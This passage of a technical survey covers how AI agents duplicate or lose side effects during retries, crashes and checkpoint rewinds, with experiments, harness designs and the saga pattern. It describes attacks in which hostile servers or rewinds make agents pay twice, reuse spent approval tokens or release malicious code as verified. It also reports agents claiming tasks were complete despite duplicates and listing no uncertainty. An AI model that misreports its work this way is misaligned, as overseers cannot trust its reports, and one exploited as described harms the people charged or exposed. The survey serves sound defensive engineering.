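| Renamed field (400) | The write never executed | Correct the request |

The experiment covered 25,930 episodes with nine models from five providers. Li ran most of them in a minimal harness and repeated part of the experiment in three production harnesses: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI. The table below shows the share of episodes with a duplicate in the minimal harness. It omits GPT-4.1, which completed only 87% of its planned episodes.

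| Fault | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Reply lost after the write | 0.5% | 18% |
| Internal error after the write | 8% | 47% |
| Late commit (90 seconds) | 56% | About 70% |
| Request delivered twice | 74% | 75% |

Frontier models usually checked whether a timed-out write had gone through before repeating it. This check protects against a lost reply but not against a late commit. In 297 late-commit episodes, the agent repeated the write within a minute of the timeout, and 69% of those episodes ended with a duplicate. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating the write also produced a duplicate.

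Waiting failed because agents started the wait too early. In nearly all of these episodes, the service's listings were delayed, and the agent waited for the documented delay from the time of the error instead of the time the write took effect. Suppose an email request times out after 30 seconds, the email goes out 90 seconds after the request, and the Sent folder takes another two minutes to show it. The email then appears 210 seconds after the request. An agent that waits two minutes from the timeout checks at 150 seconds, finds nothing and sends the email again.

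Redelivery is even harder for a model to handle, because no error prompts it to check. The eight models in the table had nearly identical duplicate rates. Duplicates depended instead on whether the write was idempotent or accepted a key, and on whether the agent had sent a key.

Li estimated how much of the explained variation in duplicates came from each factor. Where an immediate check could reveal the outcome, the model accounted for 53%. For late commits and redelivery, the model accounted for only 8%, and the service's rules on keys and read-backs accounted for 81%. The harness made little difference in either case. Li added this split after the planned analysis, so it is exploratory, but it fits the raw duplicate rates.

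Surprisingly, frontier models in the experiment duplicated more non-idempotent writes when they could read them back: 28% with an up-to-date listing and 31% with a delayed one, compared with 13% when they had no way to check. In that last case, they asked the simulated operator for help in 87% of episodes. Escalation might work less well in practice, because the simulated operator was always truthful and could see what had happened to the write. A real engineer might not check before telling the agent to try again.

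Li then changed the services so that every non-idempotent write accepted a key. The duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The models stayed the same, and their instructions changed only to include a description of the new parameter. Across four models, duplicates fell from 61% to 9% under late commits and from 74% to 7% under redelivery. Agents attached a key in 98% of episodes. This is the strongest practical result in the paper because the models, tasks and faults were the same before and after the change.

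Automatic retries by client software had the opposite effect, lowering overall exactly-once success from 72% to 50%. The more careful models had the largest drops. GPT-6 Sol fell from 79% to 51%, while the weakest of the four models tested fell from 59% to 48%. The software had already repeated the write by the time a model saw a result, so the model's habit of checking first could not prevent the repeat.

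Agents rarely noticed duplicate writes. In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes produced at least one duplicate, and the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them. In 80%, it also listed no operation as uncertain, though the instructions asked for such a list. If the hotfix agent reported its work this way, the engineer reading the report would have no reason to look for a double charge.

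LIMBO is a preprint. Its services are simulated, and Li chose which faults to inject and put one in most episodes, so its percentages don't estimate how often agents cause duplicates in real use. The tasks also ended with an instruction to perform every action exactly once, which real users often leave out. When Li removed that instruction for six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a check could resolve, and from 58% to 71% under late commits. On the resolvable faults, the rate rose from 29% to 51% for the weaker models and from 4% to 7% for the frontier models. Duplicates under redelivery barely changed, as expected, because an agent can't detect that fault by being more careful.

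Tool documentation also affected the duplicate rate. When Li removed every statement about delays and consistency from the tool descriptions, duplicates rose from 22% to 34% in the matched episodes. A warning that a write was not idempotent did not reduce duplicates.

### One key for each intended action

Once every write accepted a key, most of the remaining duplicates came from how agents handled the keys. Under late commits, agents repeated a write with its original key 432 times and caused no duplicates. Another 56 repeats followed a first attempt sent without a key, and 68% of them caused a duplicate. Adding a key to the retry doesn't help, because the original request is still in progress without one. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries caused duplicates.

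Models can also fail to use a valid key they have been given. Liu and colleagues gave models a timed-out request, its original key and an explicit statement that repeating the request with that key was safe. They then added a line showing an irrelevant second key, of the kind that might appear in a tool log. GPT-5.6 Luna recovered with the original key in 39 of 40 decisions when they labelled the second key "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when they labelled it "Candidate recovery key". In the other 30, it used the wrong key 11 times and left the problem unresolved 19 times.

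Other phrasings gave a similar gap. Neutral labels led to 113 correct recoveries out of 120, and labels that suggested recovery led to 27. The larger models GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra made no mistakes in this test. The test shows that a safe retry can depend on the wording of one line in the context, but it covered four software tasks with the models' reasoning turned off, so it is weak evidence of how often the confusion arises in practice.

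The harness can avoid these errors by choosing the key itself. The simplest method is to use a *hash* of the request, a short code calculated from its content, so that identical requests always get the same key. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* recommends hashing the workflow's identifier, the type of task and the body of the request. It warns against generating a random key at the time of the retry, since each attempt would then have a different key. Mansoor and colleagues hash the agent's identifier, the type of action, the content and a block of time.

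A key computed by hashing a request's content can't distinguish two identical actions from one repeated action. Suppose the engineer wants to bill a customer twice for $50, once for each of two servers. The requests are identical, so they get the same key, and the payment service silently drops the second charge. Adding the workflow's identifier to the hash separates charges from different runs, but not two charges in the same run. Adding a time block separates charges made on different days, but if the harness restarts in a later block, it may compute a different key for the same charge.

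Amazon's engineers faced this problem with rented servers. AWS's *New Amazon Builders’ Library Article* (2021) announced a guide in which Malcolm Featonby discusses retries. According to an excerpt from the guide on Hypothesis, a web annotation site, a caller may actually want two identical servers, so Amazon prefers callers to supply a unique identifier that indicates whether a request is new.

Hashing can also cause the opposite error when a model rewords a retry. If the model changes "Hotfix 4.2" to "Hotfix version 4.2", the hash changes and the service treats the retry as a new charge. AWS's method suits software that repeats requests word for word, but it needs a stored copy of the original request when a model might reword it.

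A better approach is for the harness to assign one key to each intended action. For the hotfix, it could list the nine side effects before the run and give "charge customer 2 for hotfix 4.2" its own key. Before sending the charge, it stores the key, the exact parameters and the time. If the model later requests the charge again, the harness finds the entry and sends the stored request, ignoring any new wording or key from the model. The key can be random, as long as the harness generates it once and reuses it.

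This method depends on the harness detecting when two tool calls have the same purpose. That is easy when the job comes with a list of invoices, and much harder when the agent decides what to buy as it goes. The harness can compare the fields that identify the purpose, such as the customer and invoice number, and ignore the description. If those fields don't show whether a call is a repeat or a new purchase, the harness should refer the call to a person.

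### Waiting out a late commit

When a service doesn't support idempotency keys, an agent can wait and then check whether the write succeeded before retrying. This can work if the service documents how long a request may stay in progress, though few do. If that limit is two minutes and a new record can take another two minutes to appear in the listing, a check four minutes after the request gives a reliable answer.

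Li tested a harness that had to guess the limit on how late a write could execute. Whenever an agent tried to repeat a write with an unknown outcome, the harness waited until the assumed limit plus the listing's delay had passed since the original request. It then checked whether the write had taken effect before allowing the repeat. In one version, every late write executed after 90 seconds. In the other, late writes executed after between 40 seconds and two hours, with *heavy-tailed* delays, meaning that very long ones were fairly common.

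| Method | Exactly once, 90-second delay | Average time | Exactly once, heavy-tailed delay | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added waiting | 39% | 2.9 min | 34% | 2.8 min |
| Assume 1 minute | 43% | 3.2 min | 42% | 2.9 min |
| Assume 2 minutes | 99% | 3.8 min | Not tested | |
| Assume 5 minutes | 99% | 6.2 min | 67% | 6.1 min |
| Assume 15 minutes | Not tested | | 71% | 14.3 min |
| Assume 1 hour | Not tested | | 84% | 49.9 min |
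| Keys on every write, attached by the harness | 93% | 1.5 min | 94% | 1.5 min |

When the delay was fixed, waiting worked almost perfectly once the assumed limit exceeded 90 seconds, and it worked better than keys as agents used them. It added about a minute to the average episode. Waiting is a good remedy for a service with a short, documented limit.

With heavy-tailed delays, extra waiting brought diminishing returns. Li drew delays between 40 seconds and two hours so that each doubling was equally likely, so a delay between 40 and 80 seconds was as likely as one between one and two hours. The range contains about seven and a half doublings, so each accounts for about 13% of delays. Raising the limit from one minute to two therefore covers as many additional delays as raising it from one hour to two, but adds only one minute to the limit instead of sixty.

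A wait of more than two hours would have covered every delay in this experiment, but an agent using a real service wouldn't know how long the delays could get. The exact success rates also depend on the distribution Li chose. For the hotfix agent, a long wait may still be acceptable for an email that nobody will read until morning, but if customers are waiting for a deployment, the agent would do better to escalate early.

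### A guard that discouraged escalation

Li also tested a *guard*, which is software that sits between the model and the tools and combines several remedies. It attaches keys where the service accepts them and checks before letting an identical write through again. If the listing is delayed, it checks again later. If no check is possible, it blocks the repeat and asks the model to escalate. It also adds a message for the model when the outcome of a write is unknown.

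With the original services, the guard raised exactly-once success for the weakest of the four models from 59% to 76%. Claude Opus 5.5, which already checked most writes itself, stayed at 77%. GPT-6 Sol fell from 79% to 76%.

The decline came from late commits. With the guard, GPT-6 Sol escalated in 3% of late-commit episodes, down from 12%, and checked and then retried in 88%, up from 59%. Duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. Li attributes the change to the guard's message that it would verify the outcome before any identical retry. This gave the model less reason to involve a person, but the guard's check, like the model's own, could not detect a request still in progress.

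The explanation is plausible but not fully tested. Li ran the guard without its message only on the two models the guard had helped most, and their duplicate rate stayed at 36%. Nobody has repeated that test on GPT-6 Sol. In the meantime, Li's advice is easy to follow. Li recommends attaching keys without telling the model and reporting uncertainty without promising to resolve it. After a timeout, for example, the harness could tell the model that the charge may still go through and that an empty list of charges does not rule this out.

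No guard can fully make up for missing keys. Li built a reference version that could see every request still in progress and block any repeat of a write that would later succeed, and it reached 87% exactly-once success. Nearly all of its remaining duplicates came from the network delivering a request twice to a service that didn't accept keys, which no software on the agent's side can prevent. Exactly-once success reached 99% when every write accepted a key and the guard attached it.

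### Other experiments on ambiguous failures

Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026), as Li describes it, used 81 software-engineering task templates in pairs. Both members of a pair produced identical timeouts, but the write had succeeded in only one. Five models retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable key. LIMBO's rate for frontier models was much lower, at 0.5%, but it used different models and tasks, and its agents had read-back tools and an instruction to act exactly once. LIMBO's weaker models came close to Sun's figure without that instruction. Sun's experiment did not include delayed listings, partly completed writes, late commits or redelivery.

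Mansoor and colleagues tested their wrapper, which checks the outcome before it retries, in 300 runs with a single model, Gemini Flash-Lite. One task was to activate a customer and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. At the highest fault level, agents without the wrapper produced duplicates in 72% of runs on the customer task and 76% on the invoice task. With the wrapper, both rates fell to 20%. The wrapper also raised the success rate on the customer task from 64% to 100%.

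These gains overstate what the wrapper would add to an ordinary agent, because Mansoor and colleagues told the comparison agent to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. Li tested a similar wrapper on agents that could check for themselves and found almost no change in frontier models. The weakest model improved from 59% to 62%. Mansoor and colleagues also used small samples of 25 runs per condition, and the reduction in duplicates was statistically significant in four of the six comparisons.

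A separate test on the customer task suggests that checking matters more than retrying. Agents that retried blindly succeeded in about 58% of runs. Agents that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80%, and those that did both in about 72%. Each retry risked another simulated network fault. The wrapper also sent idempotency keys, which should have stopped most of the remaining duplicates. They may have failed because the model rewrote some requests, which would have changed keys computed from their content, or because the simulated tools did not enforce the keys.

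Gopnal Swamy's IdempotencyBench (2026) compared several retry methods against a hidden ledger, using scripted agents that follow fixed rules instead of querying a model. According to Li, Swamy concluded that exactly-once behaviour depends on the software that executes the calls, not on the prompt, and that keys protect only if they stay the same across retries. LIMBO supports the point about stable keys, but it supports the point about prompts only for late commits and redelivery. On faults that a check could resolve, one sentence in the instructions halved the weaker models' duplicates.

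Idempotency keys and checking first make little difference if the fault occurs before the write takes effect. *UndoBench* (2026) tested this with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 on twelve workflows. Agents recovered in 78.4% of cases with simple retries, 78.9% with idempotency keys and 77.3% when they checked first. An engineer who tests an agent only by blocking requests before they reach the service would therefore see almost no benefit from keys or checks.

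## Resuming or rewinding a run after a failure

Idempotency keys and read-backs help only if the harness has a record that it already tried a write, and a crash can destroy that record. Suppose the payment service charges the second customer at 2:00 and the harness crashes before it saves the result. The steps it reruns depend on what it stored before the crash.

A checkpointing harness restarts from a saved copy of the agent's state, while a durable execution harness reuses the logged results of completed steps. Checkpoints also let an engineer rewind a run, for instance to try a different plan.

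### What runs again in LangGraph

LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, represents a job as a graph. Each *node* is a piece of code, such as one that queries the model or calls a tool. According to *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), LangGraph saves a snapshot each time a round of nodes finishes. After a crash, it loads a snapshot and runs all later nodes again, including their model queries and tool calls.

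Recovery therefore restarts the whole node. If one node bills all three customers and the harness crashes after the second charge, the node starts again from its first line and bills the first two customers again.

A resumed run can repeat an action even if nothing crashed. A LangGraph node can call an *interrupt*, which pauses the run until a person answers a question. LangChain, which develops LangGraph, documents that the node then restarts from its beginning, not from the line with the interrupt. If a node charges a customer and then asks a person whether to send a receipt, it will charge the customer again when that person answers. LangChain tells developers to put side effects after the interrupt or in a separate node. It also advises them to reread prices, stock levels and policies after a long pause, because these may have changed.

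Some developers find it awkward that code before an interrupt runs again when a node resumes. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a post on LangChain's forum, a developer describes having to split nodes in two so that the work before an interrupt runs only once. The developer found an internal flag that shows whether a node is resuming, but the flag also turns on during ordinary retries.

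Engineers also have to choose when LangGraph writes its snapshots to storage. LangChain's *Durability* lists three modes. A run that spends money should use "sync" mode, in which LangGraph saves each step's changes before the next step starts. In "async" mode it saves them while the next step runs, so a crash early in one step could also lose the record of the step before it. In "exit" mode it saves them only when the graph exits, so a crash could restart the hotfix from the beginning after several customers have already been billed.

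### What Temporal logs and replays

Temporal, a platform for durable execution, separates the *Workflow*, the code that decides what to do next, from the *Activities*, which do the work, such as calling a payment service. Its pre-release *LangGraph integration* applies this split to agents. Each node runs either as an Activity, with its own timeout and retry policy, or inside the Workflow, where it must be deterministic, always making the same choices given the same inputs.

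Temporal logs the result of each completed Activity. After a crash, it reruns the Workflow code and supplies the logged results of finished Activities instead of running them again. If the code made different choices the second time, it would no longer match the log. A model's answers vary, so the query to the model has to be an Activity.

LangGraph similarly lets a developer wrap an operation in a *task*. According to LangChain, a resumed run then retrieves the task's saved result instead of repeating the operation. For a node with several side effects, LangChain's *durable execution* recommends a separate task for each one.

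The table compares one large billing node with a log that gets a new entry after each charge. Both cases assume that the harness sends no idempotency keys.

| When the harness crashes | One checkpoint after all three charges | One log entry after each charge |
|---|---|---|
| Just before it sends the second charge | Customer 1 pays twice | Nobody pays twice |
| After customer 2 pays, before it saves the result | Customers 1 and 2 pay twice | Customer 2 pays twice |
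| Just before it sends the third charge | Customers 1 and 2 pay twice | Nobody pays twice |

Splitting the billing node into three would give LangGraph the same results as the log, provided it saves each snapshot before the next node starts. Most of the difference between the two comes from how often the harness saves.

Logging also lets an agent's harness repeat a request exactly after a crash. If the harness logs the model's answer as one step and charges the customer in the next, a crash during the charge leaves the model's request in the log, and the harness can resend it unchanged with the same key. This fails if a single step both queries the model and charges the customer, because the restart repeats both.

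### An effect that happened before the log entry

Neither design prevents the duplicate in the middle row of the table, because the payment service and the harness store their records separately and a crash can always happen between the two writes. Distributed-systems researchers call this the *output commit problem*.

Saving a step as complete before performing it doesn't help. If the harness records a charge as complete and then crashes before sending it, the customer is never billed. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 small workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and forced a failure between the action and the save. The result was wrong in 90 workflows when the action came first and in 93 when the save did.

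Those numbers confirm that the gap exists, but they don't measure how often a real crash falls into it. If each of the hotfix's nine side effects leaves a one-second gap, and the harness crashes once at a random moment in each eight-hour night, the crash lands in a gap about once in 3,200 nights. But many real crashes happen right after a call to an outside service, for example because the reply is malformed, rather than at random moments.

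An attacker can also deliberately cause a failure after an action but before the snapshot that would record it. Wu and colleagues built a LangGraph workflow in which a person approves an invoice, and a single node then pays it and fetches a receipt from a server that the attacker controls. The server waits until the payment has gone through, then returns an error. The node fails, so LangGraph resumes from a snapshot that includes the approval but not the payment, and the agent pays again. If the payment had been in its own node, that node would have finished before the receipt request failed.

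Engineers can't close the gap between a write and the record of its result from the agent's side, but they can detect when a run failed there. A harness that assigns one key to each intended action already stores the key and the request before each write, and it should add the result afterwards. If the harness restarts and finds a request without a result, the outcome of that write is unknown, and the harness can treat it like a timeout. Without the stored request, the restarted harness would treat the write as never attempted.

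### A restored agent writes a different request

Many frameworks advise developers to make tool calls safe to retry. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this advice assumes the retry will be identical to the original request, an assumption that fails when an agent is restored because the model writes the request again. Even if the model always picks its most likely next word, rounding differences on graphics processors can change what it writes.

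In their example, a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent generates a random reference number and completes the transfer. It then calls a receipt service that Bob controls, which returns a malformed reply and crashes the agent. The framework restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent generates a new reference number, so the bank finds no match in its records and sends Bob another $500. Bob can repeat the trick, and each transfer looks legitimate when an auditor examines it on its own.

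Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code's built-in checkpoints, the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that recognised duplicates by their reference number. All 10 trials that restored a checkpoint produced a duplicate, and none of the 10 trials without a restore did.

The test was small, and its design made the result almost certain. The agent generated a random reference number after the checkpoint, so a rerun would almost never produce the same one. An ordinary program that did this would also pay Bob twice. Generating the number before the checkpoint would fix the ordinary program, because it would then repeat the request word for word. A model with the same fix could still change the payment's description, the format of a field or the order of its calls.

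A restore also removes the information that agents used to avoid duplicates in Li's LIMBO experiment. Those agents usually reused their original key because it was still in their context, and the timeout message prompted them to check before retrying. A restored agent has neither the key nor the timeout message in its context, so it treats the transfer as its first attempt. The harness therefore has to keep keys and results somewhere that a restore doesn't overwrite.

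Repeating a step can also turn a failed check into a passed one. Wu and colleagues describe a release agent that runs a random sample of its tests. The sample reveals a defect, but the agent crashes before saving the result. After the restore, it draws another sample, which misses the defect, so it releases the build. As a quick fix, the harness should save the choice of tests before running them, so that a restart runs the same ones.

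### Used approvals that become usable again

Rewinding can also restore permission that the agent has already used. Zheng and colleagues imagine a customer, Alice, who legitimately requests that her data be deleted, and an employee who asks an agent to do it. A manager approves, and the agent receives a single-use token and deletes Alice's data. The employee then rewinds the agent to just after the approval, so its context contains the token but no record of its use, and tells it to delete Bob's data instead.

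This worked in both of their attempts when the approval service checked only that the token's signature was valid. When the service kept a list of used tokens, it rejected every reuse. Two attempts are enough to demonstrate the flaw in such a service, but not to estimate how many real services share it. Zheng and colleagues also cite a bug report for HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and other secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored a snapshot.

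The list of used tokens has to stay outside the checkpoint. It also helps if each token specifies what it approves. A token for deleting Alice's record couldn't be used to delete Bob's, even if a rewind made it look unused. In the hotfix, the engineer should approve deploying one particular build, so that a rewound agent can't deploy a different build under the old approval.

### Problems reported in twelve frameworks

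Zheng and colleagues also collected at least 45 reports of repeated or stale side effects across 12 agent frameworks. CrewAI users described whole jobs running twice and emails being sent again. In LangGraph, tools ran again when a run resumed, and a maintainer confirmed the problem and said the architecture made it hard to fix. Google warns in its Agent Development Kit documentation that rewinding a session can't undo effects outside it. According to Zheng and colleagues, none of the 12 frameworks guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

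The reported failures don't all have the same cause, so better checkpoints would not fix all of them. In Claude Code, a tool ran again after a user approved it. In LiveKit, a framework for building voice agents, tools ran twice because the framework had started on a reply too early. In Cursor, a code editor, undoing one agent's work also reverted the work of others. These reports show that engineers shouldn't expect a framework to prevent duplicate tool runs, but they don't show how often duplicates happen.

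### Replay the result or declare a new branch

Zheng and colleagues propose a defence, also called ACRFence, that would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible call. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the log. It would ignore fields that naturally change, such as timestamps, and look at fields that show the call's purpose, such as the amount and the recipient.

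- If the new call has the same purpose as a logged one, ACRFence returns the recorded response without carrying out the call.
- If the purpose differs, ACRFence blocks the call and shows the agent what it did before. The agent can continue only by declaring a *fork*, a new branch of the run.
- If the call would reuse a spent credential, ACRFence tells the agent before it makes the call.

If the restored hotfix agent asked to charge the second customer $50 again with a reworded invoice, it would receive the original receipt. If it asked to charge $80 instead, it would first have to declare a fork. This would make the change of plan visible but leave the original $50 charge in place, and someone would still have to decide whether to refund it.

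The rule suits agents better than strict replay does, because an engineer who rewinds a run often wants the agent to do something different. But Zheng and colleagues have not built ACRFence, so nobody knows how well it works. The model that does the comparison could misclassify a new purchase as a repeat, and an attacker could try to fool it. The log also won't contain a response that never arrived, so a charge that timed out just before the crash would still need an idempotency key or a check of whether it went through.

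An engineer can apply much of the rule without using a model to compare calls. For the hotfix, ordinary code can match each new call to the harness's list of nine intended actions. A model would be useful mainly for jobs without such a list.

### Restoring files and running processes together

A coding agent's state includes its conversation, the files it has edited, and any programs it started that are still running. If the harness restores only some of these, the agent continues from a combination that never existed.

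Wu and colleagues exploited this in Hermes, a general-purpose agent that saves copies of its working folder. The agent removed malicious code from a project and ran a security scan, which passed. A later step then failed, and the user rolled the folder back to a copy that still contained the malicious code. The passing result was still in the agent's state, so the agent released the malicious version as verified. Cline, a coding agent that runs inside a code editor, has a menu for restoring the files, the task history or both, so a user can create the same mismatch by choosing to restore only the files.

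To see how common such problems are, Wu and colleagues ran 347 benchmark tasks in each of five systems and restored a random checkpoint from each run.

| System | What it saves | Runs where needed state was missing | Runs where saved parts didn't match |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Framework state | 300 | 0 |
| CrewAI | Framework state | 328 | 0 |
| Hermes | Files, plus the last turn of conversation | 254 | 240 |
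| Cline | Files and task history | 284 | 249 |
| E2B | A whole virtual machine | 0 | 0 |

Wu and colleagues counted a problem if the affected state could change the outcome of the task, whether or not it did. A pipeline of language models made these judgments, and a manual inspection found few errors. The agent lost track of an external effect in only 2.3% of the runs, mainly because few of the benchmark tasks involved such effects.

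Running processes cause the same trouble as files. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when the harness rolls back one without the other. If it rolls back only the files, a running program still holds file contents in memory that no longer exist on disk. If it rolls back only the program, the program's memory refers to files that have since changed. For example, if the harness restores yesterday's code while the hotfix agent's test server is running, the server may keep testing the newer version it loaded earlier, and the agent will attribute the results to the restored code.

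DeltaBox is a sandbox that saves the files and the memory together. For the files, it freezes the layer the agent has been writing to and puts an empty layer on top, so going back only requires switching to an older set of layers. For memory, it makes a frozen copy of the running process, which takes up little extra space until the contents change, and writes a fuller copy to disk in the background. It captures the files and the memory between actions, when no file is half-written, and lists a checkpoint as usable only once it is complete. A restored process gets its next command after both are in place.

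Dong and colleagues measured about 11 milliseconds of work per checkpoint and about 2 milliseconds per restore. The checkpoint work fits into the time the agent spends waiting for the model. On the same coding tasks, E2B took about 1.1 seconds to save and 0.4 seconds to restore. The speed matters for agents that explore many possible solutions and backtrack often, but it makes little difference to a harness that restarts once a night. For the hotfix, the pairing is more useful than the speed.

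DeltaBox restores only what is inside the sandbox. In another of Wu and colleagues' attacks, Cline created a forwarding rule for a test mailbox, then switched the mail service to a real mailbox for a harmless check, and a malicious tool caused an error. The user rolled the task back to before Cline created the rule, but the mail service still had the real mailbox selected, so Cline created the rule there and began forwarding real mail. A deployment tool with a "current environment" setting could send a staging build to production in the same way.

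### How far back a rewind has to go

A checkpoint can contain a mistake as well as be incomplete. Wang and colleagues looked for the step where each of their 95 failed runs went wrong. In the 88 runs where they could measure this consistently, the error occurred a median of 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. In a 200-step hotfix, that would mean an error at step 36 that stayed hidden for another 134 steps. By then, the latest checkpoint would almost certainly contain the error.

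In 72% of the runs, an observation or message contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of the 68 cases. In one run, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, which a restored agent would have followed again. The remaining four had errors in state that several agents shared. Even 35 is a best case, because something other than the checkpoint has to establish that the run went wrong, and when.

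These figures deserve some caution because a language model, Claude, annotated every run, and Wang and colleagues report no human check of its annotations. The runs already had human labels for the decisive mistake, and Claude's choice fell within one step of the label in 59% of cases, though Claude and the human labelers were answering slightly different questions. The runs also came from teams of agents working mostly on research questions and programming, and almost none of the runs interacted with an outside system.

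The main difficulty for a job like the hotfix is that an early error requires a long rewind, which passes over more side effects that the restored agent may repeat. If the agent misread the staging tests and nobody notices until after the announcement, rewinding to the tests removes the misreading from its context, but also removes every record of the charges and emails. Engineers can rewind that far safely only if they don't also rewind the record of side effects.

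### Choosing restart points for the hotfix

*TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) gives useful conditions for a safe restart point. The system shuts down idle sandboxes to free memory and rebuilds them later, so it has to determine when it can do this without losing anything important. The last action and every process it started must have ended, and the harness must have recorded the outcome. No later step may depend on a program that is still running. Any files that later steps need must be in folders that the harness saves. If any condition fails, the system keeps the sandbox running.

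An engineer could combine these conditions with the other results as follows.

1. **Give each side effect its own step.** The hotfix then has nine small steps for its deployments, charges, emails and post, and a crash can leave at most the current one in doubt.
2. **Keep the record of side effects outside the checkpoints.** It holds each intended action, its key and exact request, its result, and any approval it used. Rewinding the agent never changes this record.
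3. **Put a restart point before and after each side effect.** Add one after the tests pass. If the agent needs a test server later, the harness should either start it afresh on every restart or save the whole sandbox, as DeltaBox and E2B do.
4. **Save in a fixed order.** Following Zhang and colleagues, the harness stops new actions, copies the files, and only then writes the entry that makes the restart point valid. A crash halfway through leaves the previous restart point in use.
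5. **Write down exact names and times.** Wu and colleagues found 1,357 phrases in saved agent state whose meaning depended on the moment, most often "now" and "current state". "Deploy build 4.2 to staging" still means the same thing after a restart, but "deploy the current build" may not.
6. **Compare the record with the world before the model continues.** The harness resolves every intention that has no result, checks which build each environment is running, and adds what it finds to the agent's context.
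7. **Correct the cause before rewinding for a mistake.** The engineer picks a restart point from before the error and changes the plan or instruction that produced it. Old restart points have to remain available for this. Hermes, for example, keeps only 20 per project by default.

Under these rules, the harness recovers from the crash at 2:00 by returning to the restart point before the second charge, where it finds an intention with no result. It sends the stored request with the stored key, and the payment service returns the original receipt. The harness records the result and reports the second customer's payment to the model, and the agent goes on to the third customer.

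After the agent misreads the staging tests, the engineer can rewind it to the moment before it did, but the record still lists a production deployment, three charges, three emails and a post. The harness should show her that list before the agent continues, because only she can decide whether to roll back the deployment, refund the customers or send a correction.

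## Grouping, delaying and undoing actions

Rewinding the hotfix agent leaves its side effects in place, so someone has to clean them up. A harness can reduce this cleanup by holding effects back until it has checked the whole plan, or by grouping actions so that either all of them take effect or none do. It can also run compensating actions, such as refunds, for actions that have already taken effect.

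Compensation is the easiest of these to add because it uses functions that most services already offer, but it is also the weakest. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) rates it below prevention for payments, messages, disclosures and physical actions that nobody can reverse.

### The saga pattern

Databases group actions into *transactions*. A database makes all the changes in a transaction or none of them, and it can block other users from the affected data until the transaction ends. This works badly when a transaction lasts for hours, because other users who need that data have to wait. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into short ones that take effect immediately, with other users' work running in between. The programmer writes a compensating transaction for each step, and the database guarantees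 that either every step completes or compensating transactions make up for the steps that did.

In *SagaLLM*, Chang and Geng (2025) write the steps as T₁ to Tₙ and their compensations as C₁ to Cₙ. If T₄ fails, the system runs C₃, C₂ and then C₁. It runs them in reverse because later steps often depend on earlier ones. For example, a program that opened an account and then added a subscription should cancel the subscription before closing the account.

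Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* applies the same design to jobs that span several services. An agent is usually in this position, since a payment company and an email provider won't take part in a shared transaction.

The drawback of a saga is that other people can see a step and act on it before the system reverses it. If a colleague builds a second fix on top of the hotfix at 3:00, redeploying the old version at 4:00 removes both.

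### Reversing the hotfix

| Step | Compensation | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy to staging | Redeploy the old version | Little |
| Deploy to production | Redeploy the old version | Anything customers did with the new build |
| Charge a customer | Refund | Two entries on her statement, and any overdraft fee |
| Email a customer | Send a correction | Both emails |
| Post an announcement | Delete the post | Whatever readers remember or copied |
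| Save a note | Correct the note | Little, if no other session has read it |

The note is easy to forget because it isn't a side effect. If the harness refunds all three customers but keeps the note that they have paid, the next session's agent will start from a false record.

Suppose the agent finishes the job and an alert then shows that the production build is broken. If the harness undid the steps in reverse order, it would delete the post, send corrections, refund the customers and then restore production, leaving customers on the broken build until the last step. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction* allows steps to be undone in a different order, and some in parallel. Here the harness should restore production first, then issue the refunds and delete the post at the same time. The correction emails should go out after the refunds, because an email promising a refund would be a second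 mistake if the refund failed.

Some failures should undo only part of a run. If the third customer's card has expired, the harness should leave the working fix deployed and not refund the other two customers. The engineer has to decide before the run which actions belong together. For the hotfix, the two deployments could form one group, and each customer's charge and email could form a separate group.

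### When a compensating action fails

A refund is also a write, so it can time out, happen twice or fail permanently. Microsoft advises recording progress so that the system can resume from the point of failure, and making each compensating step idempotent. The harness should therefore store each refund request and give it its own key in the record of side effects, as it does for a charge.

Some compensations fail no matter how often the harness retries them. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a reference site on connecting business software, gives the example of a bank that credits the wrong account and tries to reverse the credit after the owner has withdrawn the money. The bank then has to pursue the owner or overdraw the account. An agent shouldn't make that choice by itself. The harness should finish the compensations that don't depend on the failed one and hand the rest to a person, with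 a list of what it has and hasn't reversed.

The saga sequence also assumes that the failed step had no effect, which may be wrong when the failure is ambiguous. Suppose the second charge times out and the harness cancels the job, looks for the charge, finds nothing and skips the refund. If the charge then commits late, it bills the customer for cancelled work. Repeating the charge with its key would remove the uncertainty, but might create a charge only to refund it. It is better for the harness to leave the entry open, keep checking until the original request can no longer complete, and refund the charge if it appears. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* applies the same caution to spending limits and continues to count an uncertain effect as spent during recovery.

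### Undo commands written by a model

The first agent systems to use these ideas relied heavily on the model. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand, so an agent should act first and give its user a way to undo the action. GoEX could have the model write a command to reverse each action, and it kept a table of reversals that had worked. For databases and files, it could test a reversal in an isolated container, or use the database's own transactions or Git instead of generated reversals.

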